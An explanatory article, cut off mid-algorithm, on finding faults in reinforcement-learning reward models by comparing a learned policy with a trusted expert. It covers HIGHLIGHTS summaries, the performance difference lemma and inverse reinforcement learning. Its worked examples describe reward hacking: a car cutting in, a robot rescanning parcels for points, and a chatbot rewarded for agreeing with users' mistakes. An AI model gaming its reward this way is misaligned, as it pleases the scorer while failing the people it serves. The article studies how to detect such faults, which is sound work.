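# Debugging reward models by comparing a learned policy with a known expert

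## Policies, reward models and ways of explaining a whole policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what happened, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Developers have used it to build programs that play video games, control robots and drive simulated cars, and to shape chatbots' answers. For many of these tasks, nobody can write down the right scoring rule, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to supply the score, usually from human judgements of good and bad behaviour. If the reward model gives high scores to the wrong behaviour, the agent learns that behaviour.

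One way to look for such a fault is to compare the agent with another whose behaviour people already trust, find the situations in which the two act differently, and check whether the reward model caused each difference. The idea comes from research on explaining agents to people, and it is easiest to understand in light of what that research can and cannot do with one agent at a time.

### One merge on a motorway

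Suppose a self-driving car in the middle lane has to move into the right-hand lane, where another car is already travelling. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) simulates a task of this kind. The numbers here are only illustrative.

The state is the agent's description of the situation at a given moment, here the position, speed, heading and steering angle of both cars. An action is something the agent can do next. Real driving agents choose among small adjustments of speed and steering, but to keep the arithmetic short, the agent in this example chooses between two whole manoeuvres: speed up and merge in front of the other car, or slow down and merge behind it. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action. It can be deterministic, with one action for each state, written $\pi(s) = a$, or it can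 give a probability for each action in a state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

The agent receives a reward after every action and is trained to maximise the expected total of future rewards, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. The state value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total it can expect if it follows $\pi$ from state $s$ onwards. The difference, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, is the advantage of the action, which measures how much better or worse it is than following the policy in that state.

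The true reward is the one the developers would write if they could state exactly what they want. Suppose it gives 10 points for a completed merge, subtracts 1 point for each second the merge takes, and subtracts 8 points if the car forces the driver behind it to brake hard. Merging in front takes three seconds and makes the other driver brake hard, so it earns 10 − 3 − 8 = −1. Merging behind takes six seconds and doesn't make anyone brake hard, so it earns 10 − 6 = 4.

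Instead of writing this rule down, the developers showed people pairs of video clips from the car's forward camera, asked which drive was better, and trained a reward model on the answers. The clips showed whether the merge succeeded and how long it took, but not the driver behind. The reward model therefore gives 10 points for the merge, subtracts 1 per second, and has no term for the braking. Under this model, merging in front earns 7 and merging behind earns 4. An agent trained on it will cut in every time, and for that agent's policy the advantage of merging behind is 4 − 7 = −3.

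To the developers, training appears to be going well. The average score climbs and levels off at 7 per merge, the highest that either manoeuvre can earn. The score doesn't reveal the fault because it comes from the faulty reward model. The true reward is −1 per merge, but the developers can't compute it, which is why they needed a reward model. Reward hacking means getting a high score from the reward model but a poor result on the true reward.

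Gajcin and colleagues make a related point about driving. A policy trained with a severe penalty for coming close to other cars and another trained with a penalty for arriving late can drive quite differently, even though each earns a high average reward under its own reward function. Comparing their average rewards therefore doesn't show which policy is preferable.

Bad driving can have causes other than a faulty reward. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a fleet of robotaxis that learned to brake needlessly hard near cyclists, and lists several possible causes of such failures: the agent may lack information, it may have met situations unlike its training, or the incentives may have made the behaviour inevitable. The merging car could cut in because the reward model doesn't account for the driver behind, or because the car's sensors don't detect that driver.

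### Explaining one action, explaining a policy

Explanations of such agents differ in scope. A local explanation gives the reason for one action in one state, while a global explanation describes how the policy behaves across its states. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) illustrates the difference with a medical agent. A local explanation might give the reasons for prescribing a particular drug to one patient, whereas a global one would show which treatment the agent would choose for each of a range of patients.

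A developer looking for a fault in a reward model can learn a lot from a local explanation of a single decision, such as a particular merge, but needs to suspect that decision first. A saliency map, a common local tool, marks which parts of the input weighed most on a decision. If the developer picks a scene at random, the map will usually explain an unremarkable decision. Global explanation is meant to give an overview of the whole policy.

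Rachum and colleagues pooled three earlier surveys and counted 105 papers on explaining single actions and 192 on explaining policies. Only three were about what the agent is optimising, which is the question most closely related to faults in the reward.

Saulières, in a survey of more than 250 papers, groups methods for explaining whole policies into four families. One makes the policy readable, for instance by training a decision tree to imitate a neural network. The others make the description of the environment readable, give the user visual tools for inspecting the agent, or summarise the policy by showing selected pieces of behaviour. A readable policy would be ideal for debugging, since a developer could look up the branch that handles merging. But Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, note that rules and trees often fail when the environment has many dimensions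 or the agent sees only part of it. Summaries scale better, and the comparison methods developed directly from them.

### HIGHLIGHTS

The standard summary method is an algorithm that Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, modelled on the clips that sports scouts compile to judge a player. Nobody can watch an agent in every state, so the algorithm has a budget of $k$ clips and must decide which moments deserve them. It ranks states by importance:

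$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A state's importance is the Q-value of its best action minus the Q-value of its worst. A state is therefore important if the choice there makes a large difference to the agent's future reward. Amir and Amir give the example of a driver deciding where to turn. In a city, the decision has low importance because the next turning will usually do just as well. It has high importance on a highway, where missing the exit can cause a long delay.

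The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and computes the importance of each state as the agent reaches it. It adds every state to the summary until the summary is full. After that, a new state replaces the least important one only if the new state is more important. The summary also includes the states around each chosen state, because a single frame of a drive is hard to interpret. In their experiments, Amir and Amir used 50 simulated games and five clips of 40 states each, with ten of those states following the important one, and a minimum gap of 50 states so that clips would not overlap.

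A summary that shows five clips of nearly the same emergency wastes most of its space. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces that state if the new one is more important. Less important scenes can then stay in the summary if they differ from the rest.

Amir and Amir acknowledge that the formula has a weakness when many actions are available, because the worst one may be something the agent would never consider. If the merge had a third option, steering straight into the other car, with a Q-value of −1000, the importance of the state would rise from 3 to 1007, although the real decision would still be whether to merge in front or behind. Amitai and Amir, in *I Don't Think So* (2021), use a later version of the score, which they credit to 2020 work by Huber and others, that subtracts the second-best Q-value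 from the best. By that measure the merge still scores 3 with the third option added. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 review, mentions other criteria: states that the agent visits unusually often or rarely, states in which it is confident or undecided, and local peaks and troughs of the state value.

Amir and Amir tested whether the clips help people choose the better agent. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. They showed 40 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, summaries of two agents at a time and asked which agent should play on their behalf. Participants received a bonus for choosing the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening minutes of play, and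 2.4 times as high as with random clips, though the advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair trained on 400 and 2,000 games. Opening play was misleading in the easiest comparison, apparently because the best agent took more risks early and viewers mistook this for poor play. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for every pair. The diverse variant raised the odds of telling the two weakest agents apart to about four times those with the plain version, but made no significant difference for the other pairs.

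Viewers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, on the pair where HIGHLIGHTS helped most compared with random clips, people chose more accurately but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary do not know what it left out.

These are good results on whether people can spot the stronger player. But the three agents had the same reward function and differed in how long they had trained, so the results are little evidence about whether people can spot a wrong reward. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing that. Huber and colleagues adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to agents that run on neural networks and gave three Pac-Man agents different rewards: the ordinary game score, a reward only for eating power pills, and the game score with an extra penalty of 100 for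 being caught by a ghost. The 133 participants were better at picking out the objects that mattered to each agent's strategy when they saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips than when they saw clips of likely situations. Saliency maps laid over the clips added no significant improvement. So a summary of one agent can reveal what it was rewarded for, at least when the difference is as coarse as rewarding only power pills.

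### Asking questions, leaving the beaten track, and summaries in words

A summary chooses scenes for the viewer, whereas the system in Hayes and Shah's *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017) leaves more of the choice to the person. It describes a robot's controller and answers general and targeted questions about it, whether the controller was programmed as if-then logic or learned by reinforcement learning. One stated purpose is to let non-experts diagnose faults. A developer who asked such a system when the car merges in front of other traffic could learn the answer immediately. But the developer has to think of the question, and Amir and colleagues object that methods of this kind demand a lot of manual exploration without ensuring that the user understands the overall strategy.

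Another limitation of clips and answers drawn from ordinary runs is that they cover only the states the agent usually visits. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) try to show how the agent behaves in other states. They run the agent, pause at a random moment, and let a separate exploration policy steer it to an unusual but reachable state. They then return control to the agent and record what it does.

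Frost and colleagues tested the method on a small grid world of four connected rooms, with an agent that had learned to reach its goal from one room and usually failed from another. After watching ten clips, participants had to pick the agent's real behaviour in the unfamiliar room from three videos, so guessing would give 33.3 per cent. Those who had seen the exploratory clips scored 36.4 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for those who saw the agent's most decisive moments and 4 per cent for those who saw random clips. But each group had only ten people, and a score three points above chance is little evidence that participants understood the agent. The very low scores are more informative, because they seem to show viewers generalising from the familiar room. Clips from that room showed an agent that nearly always succeeded, and viewers seem to have assumed it would do the same in the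 unfamiliar room and picked a wrong video in which the agent always succeeded. Participants also had to predict whether the agent would succeed from a given position, and their results did not differ significantly between the three kinds of clip.

The newest approach describes the agent in text instead of video. Admoni and colleagues convert each observation and action into a short caption, collect the captions from many episodes, and have a language model describe the agent's goals and habits. If the record is too long for the model, it summarises the parts and then summarises the summaries. The program generates several candidate descriptions and keeps one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual. With GPT-4 Turbo, which is much weaker than the models of 2026, the descriptions covered 84 per cent of the points that human experts made about the same agents, and about 84 per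 cent of the model's points matched the experts' judgement, counting partial matches as half.

In a study with 192 people, 75.5 per cent preferred the written summary to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, but readers were not significantly better than viewers at matching a summary to the right agent among three. The preference may affect whether people use the tool, but given what Amir and Amir found about confidence and accuracy, it is weak evidence that written summaries would help people find more faults. A written summary of the merging car might well say, accurately, that it changes lanes quickly and reliably, which would read as praise. Admoni and colleagues list summaries that contrast policies, including policies from different reward functions, as future work.

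### Two agents with the same summary

The natural way to compare two agents with these tools, summarising each and comparing the summaries, can fail. In a small example, agent A was trained on the faulty reward model and cuts in, while agent B was trained on the true reward and merges behind. Each state in the table has two actions, so both versions of the importance score give the same value.

| State | Agent A | Importance for A | Agent B | Importance for B |
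|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | brakes | 1000 | brakes | 1000 |
| Light turns red, cross traffic moving | stops | 800 | stops | 800 |
| Car ahead stops suddenly | brakes | 600 | brakes | 600 |
| Merge beside another car | merges in front | 3 | merges behind | 5 |
| Cyclist at the roadside | passes close | 1 | moves over | 4 |

With a budget of three clips, HIGHLIGHTS picks the pedestrian, the red light and the stopping car for both agents. The agents differ in every merge and with every cyclist, but the two summaries show the same scenes with the same actions, so a careful viewer would conclude that the agents drive alike. Agent A loses 5 points of true reward per merge, or 100 points a day over twenty merges, in situations that neither summary contains.

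A larger budget would solve the problem in this example, since five clips would cover all five states. A real drive has many thousands of states, and enough kinds of emergency to fill any summary that a person would watch to the end. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would remove near-copies and so make room for lower-ranked states, but every distinct kind of emergency would still come before the merge.

A summary can also fail to reveal what the reward model leaves out. A state's importance is calculated from the agent's own Q-values, which estimate reward from the reward model, so an omitted consequence cannot make a state more important. Rewarding something too highly has the opposite effect, because it creates large gaps between Q-values wherever that thing is within reach. This fits the success of Huber and colleagues' participants with the agent that pursued power pills. Amir and Amir raise the broader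 concern that different agents may rate different states as important, and that a poor agent may fail to single out the states people care about.

Comparing the actions directly avoids the ranking problem. The rows of the table show that A and B choose different actions at the merge and the cyclist, however little importance either state has. Amir and Amir suspected in 2018 that states where two agents act differently would help a person choose between them more than two separate summaries would. Amitai and Amir later turned this suggestion into an algorithm.

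### The proposal to use a known expert

One of the two agents being compared can be chosen because it is trusted. Gajcin and colleagues suggest this in one sentence of their introduction, which says that comparing policies could help developers debug imperfect models by "locating situations where they differ from a known expert model". They use the idea to motivate the study of policy comparison, but their experiment compares a cautious driver with a fast one, both competent, and does not test whether an expert helps anyone find a fault. They also refer to imperfect models in general, and a model can be imperfect for reasons unrelated to its reward.

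Still, the proposal is useful. Someone watching a summary of agent A has to notice unaided that cutting in is wrong, whereas comparing A with a trusted driver produces a list of situations to examine and, for each one, the action a good driver would take instead. The developer can then ask why the reward model scores merging in front at 7 and merging behind at 4, when the expert merges behind.

The expert must be trustworthy on the specific behavior being checked. If the trusted driver also cuts in at the merge, the comparison shows no difference there and the fault stays hidden. Calling the expert "known" therefore assumes that somebody has already established, without relying on the suspect reward model, that the expert's policy behaves well on this task.

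### Kinds of reference policy

A reference policy is any policy the learned policy is compared with, whether or not it counts as an expert. How much a developer can learn from the comparison depends on what access they have to the reference policy.

| Reference policy | Its action in any chosen state | Its course if left in charge | Its Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another reinforcement learning agent, with its value estimates | yes | yes, given a simulator | yes |
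| An earlier or smaller trusted model without value estimates | yes | yes, given a simulator | no |
| A human expert on call | yes, but slowly | only in a simulator the person can operate | no |
| Recordings of human experts | only in recorded states | only the course on record | no |

Gajcin and colleagues assume the most access to the policies and the environment. They assume that they can query either policy for its action in any state, read both policies' Q-values, and know how the environment responds to each action. With this access, a developer can start both drivers from the same point in the merge, run each separately, and compare where they end up. The Q-values also estimate how much each agent stood to gain or lose by its choice. Comparing them between agents requires care because each agent's Q-values are on the scale of its own reward function, so a 7 from one may represent a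 smaller gain than a 4 from the other.

An earlier version of the same system, or a smaller model that people trust, often has no Q-values. Most language models lack them. They give a probability for each possible next word on any prompt, so a developer can find where two models diverge and let each finish its answer. But their outputs don't include an estimate of how much reward depends on the choice, so the developer needs another way to judge which disagreements matter.

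Human experts are the reference that people have most reason to trust in medicine or driving, but they are also the hardest to query. A driving instructor can say what to do in a few dozen scenes, but hardly in a hundred thousand. More often, developers have only a record of the expert's past decisions. That record covers only the states the instructor met, and a good instructor may never have entered the state that agent A creates by cutting in. Developers can instead train a model to imitate the recorded decisions, then query it in any state. However, its outputs are guesses in states far from the recorded ones, so a disagreement there may come from the model's error rather than a fault in the learned policy.

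## What a difference between policies says about the reward: the theory

A developer who can query an expert in every state will usually find far more disagreements than anyone can examine, and most of them won't matter. A standard result in reinforcement learning helps to sort them by dividing the total difference in reward between two policies into shares, one for each disagreement.

### The performance difference lemma

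Kakade and Langford proved the result, known as the performance difference lemma, in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) while working out how to improve a policy in small, safe steps. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard's 1960 work for the lemma.

Let $\pi$ be the learned policy, $\pi_E$ the expert, and $J$ a policy's expected total reward, without a discount, over a run of $T$ decisions. Suppose the learned policy makes the first $k$ decisions of a run and the expert makes the rest. The expected total reward is $J(\pi_E)$ when $k = 0$, because the expert makes every decision, and $J(\pi)$ when $k = T$, because the learned policy does.

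Moving the handover one decision later changes one thing. In the state $s$ where the expert would have taken over, the learned policy now chooses one more action, $a$, and the expert continues from there. The expected total changes by $Q^E(s,a) - V^E(s)$, which is the expert's advantage for that action, $A^E(s,a)$. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end takes $T$ such steps, and adding up the changes gives the lemma:

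$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_E) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[A^E(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The average is over states that the learned policy reaches, because the learned policy took every earlier action. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) derives the discounted version by adding and subtracting the value the expert would obtain after the learned policy's first action, then repeating the step. Discounting by $\gamma$ multiplies the term for decision $t$ by $\gamma^t$.

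If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, its advantage for that action is zero. The gap in return therefore comes entirely from states where the two policies disagree. Each of these states contributes the expert's advantage for the learned policy's action, multiplied by how often the learned policy visits that state.

The equation also holds for any reward function, as *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) states, so a developer who doesn't know the true reward can still compute the shares with the reward model. For the single merge on the motorway, cutting in has a share of −1 − 4 = −5 under the true reward and 7 − 4 = +3 under the reward model. A positive share under the reward model shows where the model rewards the agent for deviating from the expert.

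### An example with two states

Suppose every run passes through state 1 and half of all runs also pass through state 2, whatever the agent does in state 1. The expert and the learned policy choose different actions in both states.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How often a run gets there | always | half the time |
| True reward, expert's action | 8 | 10 |
| True reward, learned action | 5 | 9 |
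| Reward model, expert's action | 8 | 10 |
| Reward model, learned action | 12 | 11 |
| Share of the true gap | −3 | −0.5 |
| Share of the reward model's gap | +4 | +0.5 |

The learned policy earns 3.5 fewer points of true reward per run than the expert, but the reward model scores it 4.5 points higher. The developer can see only the 4.5-point difference. State 1 accounts for 4 of those points, so it is the first place to look for an error in the reward model.

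If the expert's policy is the best possible one under the true reward, the developer can also infer a minimum size for the reward model's error, because no action can have a positive true advantage over the expert. In state 1 the reward model rates the learned action 4 points above the expert's, so it must overrate that action, relative to the expert's, by at least 4 points. The actual error is 7 points, because the learned action is truly 3 points worse. In state 2 the developer can infer an error of at least 1 point, and the actual error is 2.

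This inference holds only if the expert is right in that particular state. An agent that has found a better action than the expert's will also show a positive share there, so the developer has to examine the state to tell an improvement from a fault.

Ranking by share can also hide a rare but severe fault. Suppose a third state turns up in one run in a thousand, and the reward model gives the agent 300 points too many there. Its share is 0.3, lower than both of the others. Kakade and Langford observe that improvements in unlikely states barely change the average total reward, and they recommend starting runs from a more even spread of states. A developer looking for dangerous faults could do the same, or rank the advantages before weighting them by frequency.

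### Whose states to use

An agent sometimes has to give up a little reward to reach a place where it can exploit a fault in its reward model. For example, a warehouse robot should carry a parcel to the door, but its reward model mistakenly gives it 10 points for rescanning the parcel. At a junction, the robot turns back to the scanner, losing 1 point for the delay, rescans the parcel and then heads for the door. The expert would go straight to the door from the junction, and if it were at the scanner, it would leave without using it.

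The reward model's gap is +9. With the expert's advantages, the turn at the junction has a share of −1, because an expert who took over after the turn would only have lost time. The second scan has a share of +10. The lemma points to the scanner, where the reward is wrong. However, a developer who dismissed every negative share as clumsiness would misread the turn at the junction.

Exchanging the roles of the two policies gives a version of the lemma that averages over the expert's states and uses the learned policy's advantages:

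$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_E) = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The expert never goes back to the scanner, so this version assigns all 9 points to the junction. It shows where the agent's plan departs from the expert's, but not what the agent was trying to achieve. However, it suits recordings of human experts because it uses only the recorded states and actions. The developer still needs accurate Q-values for the learned policy, including for actions the agent seldom tries.

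The equality fails for a third combination, the expert's states with the expert's advantages, which is tempting when all the available data come from the expert. The learned policy's actions take it to states that the expert never visits, and the sum leaves those states out. Kakade and Langford call this kind of problem a measure mismatch.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) adapts an earlier result to show that the true gap is at least the sum minus a penalty that grows with the distance between the two policies. The paper uses this bound to train simple policies that closely imitate complex ones, where the penalty can be small. The bound is useless for debugging because the penalty is far too large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, but the paper's simplified penalty is at least 495,000 whenever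 two deterministic policies differ in even one state.

### Reading the reward from two sets of probabilities

Language models usually come without Q-values, but the way developers train them allows a different calculation. Developers often start from an existing model $\pi_0$ and train it to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from $\pi_0$. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the training maximises

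$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting the result turns the objective into

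$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The expectation in the second is a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, which is never negative and is zero only if they are the same. The objective is therefore highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Taking logarithms of the definition gives the identity:

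$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The log-ratio of the trained model to the starting model equals the reward divided by the penalty weight, plus a constant for each prompt.

Suppose a user's question contains a mistake. The starting model corrects the mistake 80 per cent of the time and goes along with it 20 per cent of the time. After training with $\beta = 0.1$, it does each half the time. The log-ratio is $\log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92$ for going along and $\log(0.5/0.8) = -0.47$ for correcting. The constant cancels when we subtract one from the other, and multiplying the difference, 1.39, by $\beta$ shows that the reward was 0.139 higher for going along with the mistake. The constant doesn't cancel between different prompts, so we can't tell from the log-ratios whether the model received more reward on one question than on another.

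The identity holds only at the optimum. If training had stopped when the model was going along with the mistake 35 per cent of the time, the same calculation would give 0.077, a little over half the real difference. A network may also be unable to represent the optimal policy, or may change its answers to one prompt because of what it learned from other prompts. The formula would also assign a "reward" to the difference between any two models, even if the later one never went through reward training. Researchers who reconstruct rewards from language models therefore have to check the result against something else.

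In a task with many steps, the log-probabilities contain less information about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), study agents that earn a bonus, with weight $\lambda$, for keeping their choices random. For any function $v$ of the state, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

leads to exactly the same policy, where $s'$ is the next state. A developer who knew every probability in the agent's policy would still have to choose among infinitely many rewards. A chatbot's answer to a single prompt escapes most of this problem because the whole answer counts as one action with no next state, which leaves only $v$, the constant for the prompt.

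### Different rewards, the same policy

The extra terms in that formula are an example of reward shaping, which developers use on purpose to speed up training. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that adding a term of the form

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to a reward never changes which policy is best, whatever function $\Phi$ is. Suppose a reward model pays the car 5 extra points for entering the right-hand lane and takes 5 points back when it leaves the lane or the run ends. The scores look quite different at each moment, but the additions cancel over the run. If the model forgot to take the points back, the car could gain by weaving in and out of the lane. An early agent that was learning to ride a bicycle had a fault of this kind: it earned a bonus for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in circles.

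Shaping doesn't change the shares in the performance difference lemma, because it lowers $Q^E(s,a)$ and $V^E(s)$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and so leaves the advantage the same. A developer who compares two reward models by their scores at each step can mistake shaping for a fault. Using the lemma avoids this error.

Other ambiguities are more serious. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out to describe all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. One of them is always the reward that is zero everywhere, since it makes all policies equally good (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*). More plausible rewards can fit an expert's behaviour just as well.

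An agent can match the expert in every situation the developer tests even though its reward model is wrong. Suppose the merging car's reward model does include a penalty for making another driver brake hard, but subtracts 4 points instead of 8. Merging in front then earns 10 − 3 − 4 = 3, and merging behind still earns 4. The agent merges behind, as the expert does, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error. In heavier traffic, merging behind takes eight seconds instead of six and earns only 2, so the agent merges in front, although the true reward is still −1 for merging in front and 2 for merging behind.

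A disagreement doesn't identify the error either. The original agent cut in because its reward model had no term for braking. An agent whose model penalised braking correctly but took off 3 points per second instead of 1 would also cut in, because that model gives −7 for merging in front and −8 for merging behind. A neural network gives only the total score, so the developer can't tell from this merge alone which term is wrong. A merge where going behind takes only four seconds would distinguish the two errors. The agent with no braking term would still cut in (7 points against 6), while the one with the heavy time penalty would merge behind (−2 against −7).

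Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much an expert's behaviour reveals about the reward in general. A perfect expert reveals less than a slightly unreliable one. A perfect driver merges behind whether the penalty for braking is 8 or 4, so the driver's behaviour doesn't show which penalty applies. Suppose instead that the driver sometimes slips, and chooses each manoeuvre with a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. The driver then cuts in on 0.7 per cent of merges if the penalty is 8 and 27 per cent if it is 4, so the frequency of the mistake shows how bad the driver thinks it is.

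Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of an expert with this kind of noise reveals the reward up to shaping and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average. That is enough to rank every policy correctly. A perfect expert's behaviour is enough only in the trivial case of one state and two actions.

The proof assumes that the expert's mistakes follow the formula. For ranking policies, the result tolerates only one departure from it, a wrong estimate of how noisy the expert is, and there is little reason to think that human mistakes are so regular. The guarantee also fails if actions have different consequences where the developer will use the reward, or if the discount changes. Even if the consequences change in only one state, the recovered reward can be as wrong as possible on Skalse and Abate's measure.

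These results apply to someone who has only the expert's behaviour and wants to recover the reward. The developer of a learned policy also has the reward model, and only needs to find out whether it conflicts with the expert's behaviour.

### What a trusted expert can still rule out

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show how to draw conclusions without knowing the true reward. They take all the rewards that fit the available feedback, called the feasible set, and calculate the smallest and largest gap between two policies under any of these rewards. The midpoint between these two values is the safest estimate of the gap, and it can be wrong by at most half the width of the range.

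One experiment tested this on a simulated road with three lanes and three kinds of object, which a person called Alice values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm didn't know these values. It had to estimate how much better always steering right was for Alice than always steering left, using six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons. The true answer was 0.39. The feasible rewards allowed anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm estimated 0.2, the midpoint, with an error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, as most methods do, could have given an error of about 1.64.

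The example is tiny, and Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm exact descriptions of both policies and the road. Still, the range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback were not enough to determine which policy Alice would prefer. A developer who got this result would at least know that more feedback was needed.

Their framework doesn't require a perfect expert. The developer can state that the expert's total reward is at most $t$ below the best possible total, and the feasible set then contains every reward for which that is true. No policy can earn more than the best possible total, so under any feasible reward the learned policy can beat the expert by at most $t$. A reward model that puts the learned policy more than $t$ ahead of the expert is therefore outside the feasible set.

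In the two-state example, the reward model's gap was 4.5. A developer can conclude that the reward model is wrong if they are sure that the expert is within 2 points of the best, but not if they think the expert might be 5 points short. The developer has to choose $t$ on the reward model's scale, which is hard when its points have no obvious meaning. A gap smaller than $t$ doesn't show that the reward model is right.

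### Inverse reinforcement learning as an automated comparison

A developer can have an algorithm change the reward until the learned policy behaves like the expert, instead of examining disagreements one at a time. Several methods of inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from behaviour) do this.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features that the developer has listed, such as collisions or time spent in each lane. A policy's expected reward is then the same weighted sum of its average feature counts. The algorithm starts with any policy. It then repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, and trains a new policy to maximize the reward under those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a small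 margin.

In a simpler version of the algorithm, the new weights are the expert's feature counts minus the closest counts found so far. In the merge example, let the three features be a completed merge, the time in tens of seconds, and hard braking by another driver. The expert's counts are (1, 0.6, 0) and the faulty agent's are (1, 0.3, 1). Suppose the car can also hang back and merge after ten seconds, with counts (1, 1, 0).

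1. The expert's counts minus the agent's are (0, 0.3, −1). These weights punish hard braking, which is right, but they also reward slowness.
2. The best policy under these weights is to hang back for ten seconds.
3. Mixing the cutting-in policy and the hanging-back policy in the best proportion gets as close as possible to the expert's counts. The remaining difference is (0, −0.27, −0.19), which punishes both delay and braking.
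4. The best policy under the new weights is to merge behind, as the expert does.

The final weights make ten seconds of delay 1.43 times as bad as a hard braking, while the true ratio is 1.25. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but they guarantee a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under that reward.

They tested the algorithm in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. After 30 rounds per style, they inspected the resulting policies and picked one, and in each case the chosen policy drove recognisably like the demonstration. Most of the weights made sense. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for a careful driver and +0.234 for one who tried to hit other cars. But it was +0.009 for a driver who kept to the middle lane and ignored the traffic, which would mean, if the weights were read as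 motives, that this driver slightly preferred to crash.

The guarantee also depends on which features the developer lists. If the developer leaves out hard braking, the expert's counts are (1, 0.6) and the agent's are (1, 0.3), so the first comparison suggests only that the expert prefers to take longer. The algorithm then trains the policy that hangs back, finds that a mixture of the two policies matches the expert's average time exactly, and stops. The resulting car cuts in on 57 per cent of merges and hangs back on the rest.

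Many different mixtures can match the same counts. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the most random way of behaving that matches the expert's counts, to avoid assuming anything beyond the data. Under the resulting model, the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its reward. Training raises the weight of every feature that appears more in the expert's behaviour than in the learner's, and lowers the weight of every feature that appears less. Ziebart and colleagues used the method to learn route preferences from more than 100,000 miles of driving by Pittsburgh taxi drivers.

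The principle removes the arbitrary choice of mixture, but neither algorithm can add a feature that the developer didn't think of. In the merge example, if hard braking isn't on the list of features, the most random way to match the expert's average time still cuts in 38 per cent of the time. A person who looks at the merge where the two policies differ, however, may notice the driver behind.

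## Finding the states where two policies diverge: algorithms and simulations

A developer who wants to look at the merge where two drivers differ first has to find it among many thousands of states where nothing of interest happens. Few researchers have worked on this search. Only two of the 29 works on summarising policies that Saulières lists compare one policy with another: the study by Gajcin and colleagues, and *I Don't Think So*, in which Amitai and Amir present the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm. Other researchers have built tools for much the same purpose, which differ in what they require and which states they can reach.

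### The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm

In a very small environment, a program could query both policies in every state and list the differences. Driving has too many states for that, so DISAGREEMENTS compares the agents while one of them drives.

1. One agent, the Leader, controls the car. In each state the program also queries the other agent, the Disagreer, for the action it would take.
2. If the two actions match, the Leader carries on.
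3. If they differ, the program saves the state as a disagreement state. It then lets the Disagreer drive for $h$ steps and records where it goes.
4. The program resets the simulator to the disagreement state. The Leader takes its own action and drives on to the next disagreement.
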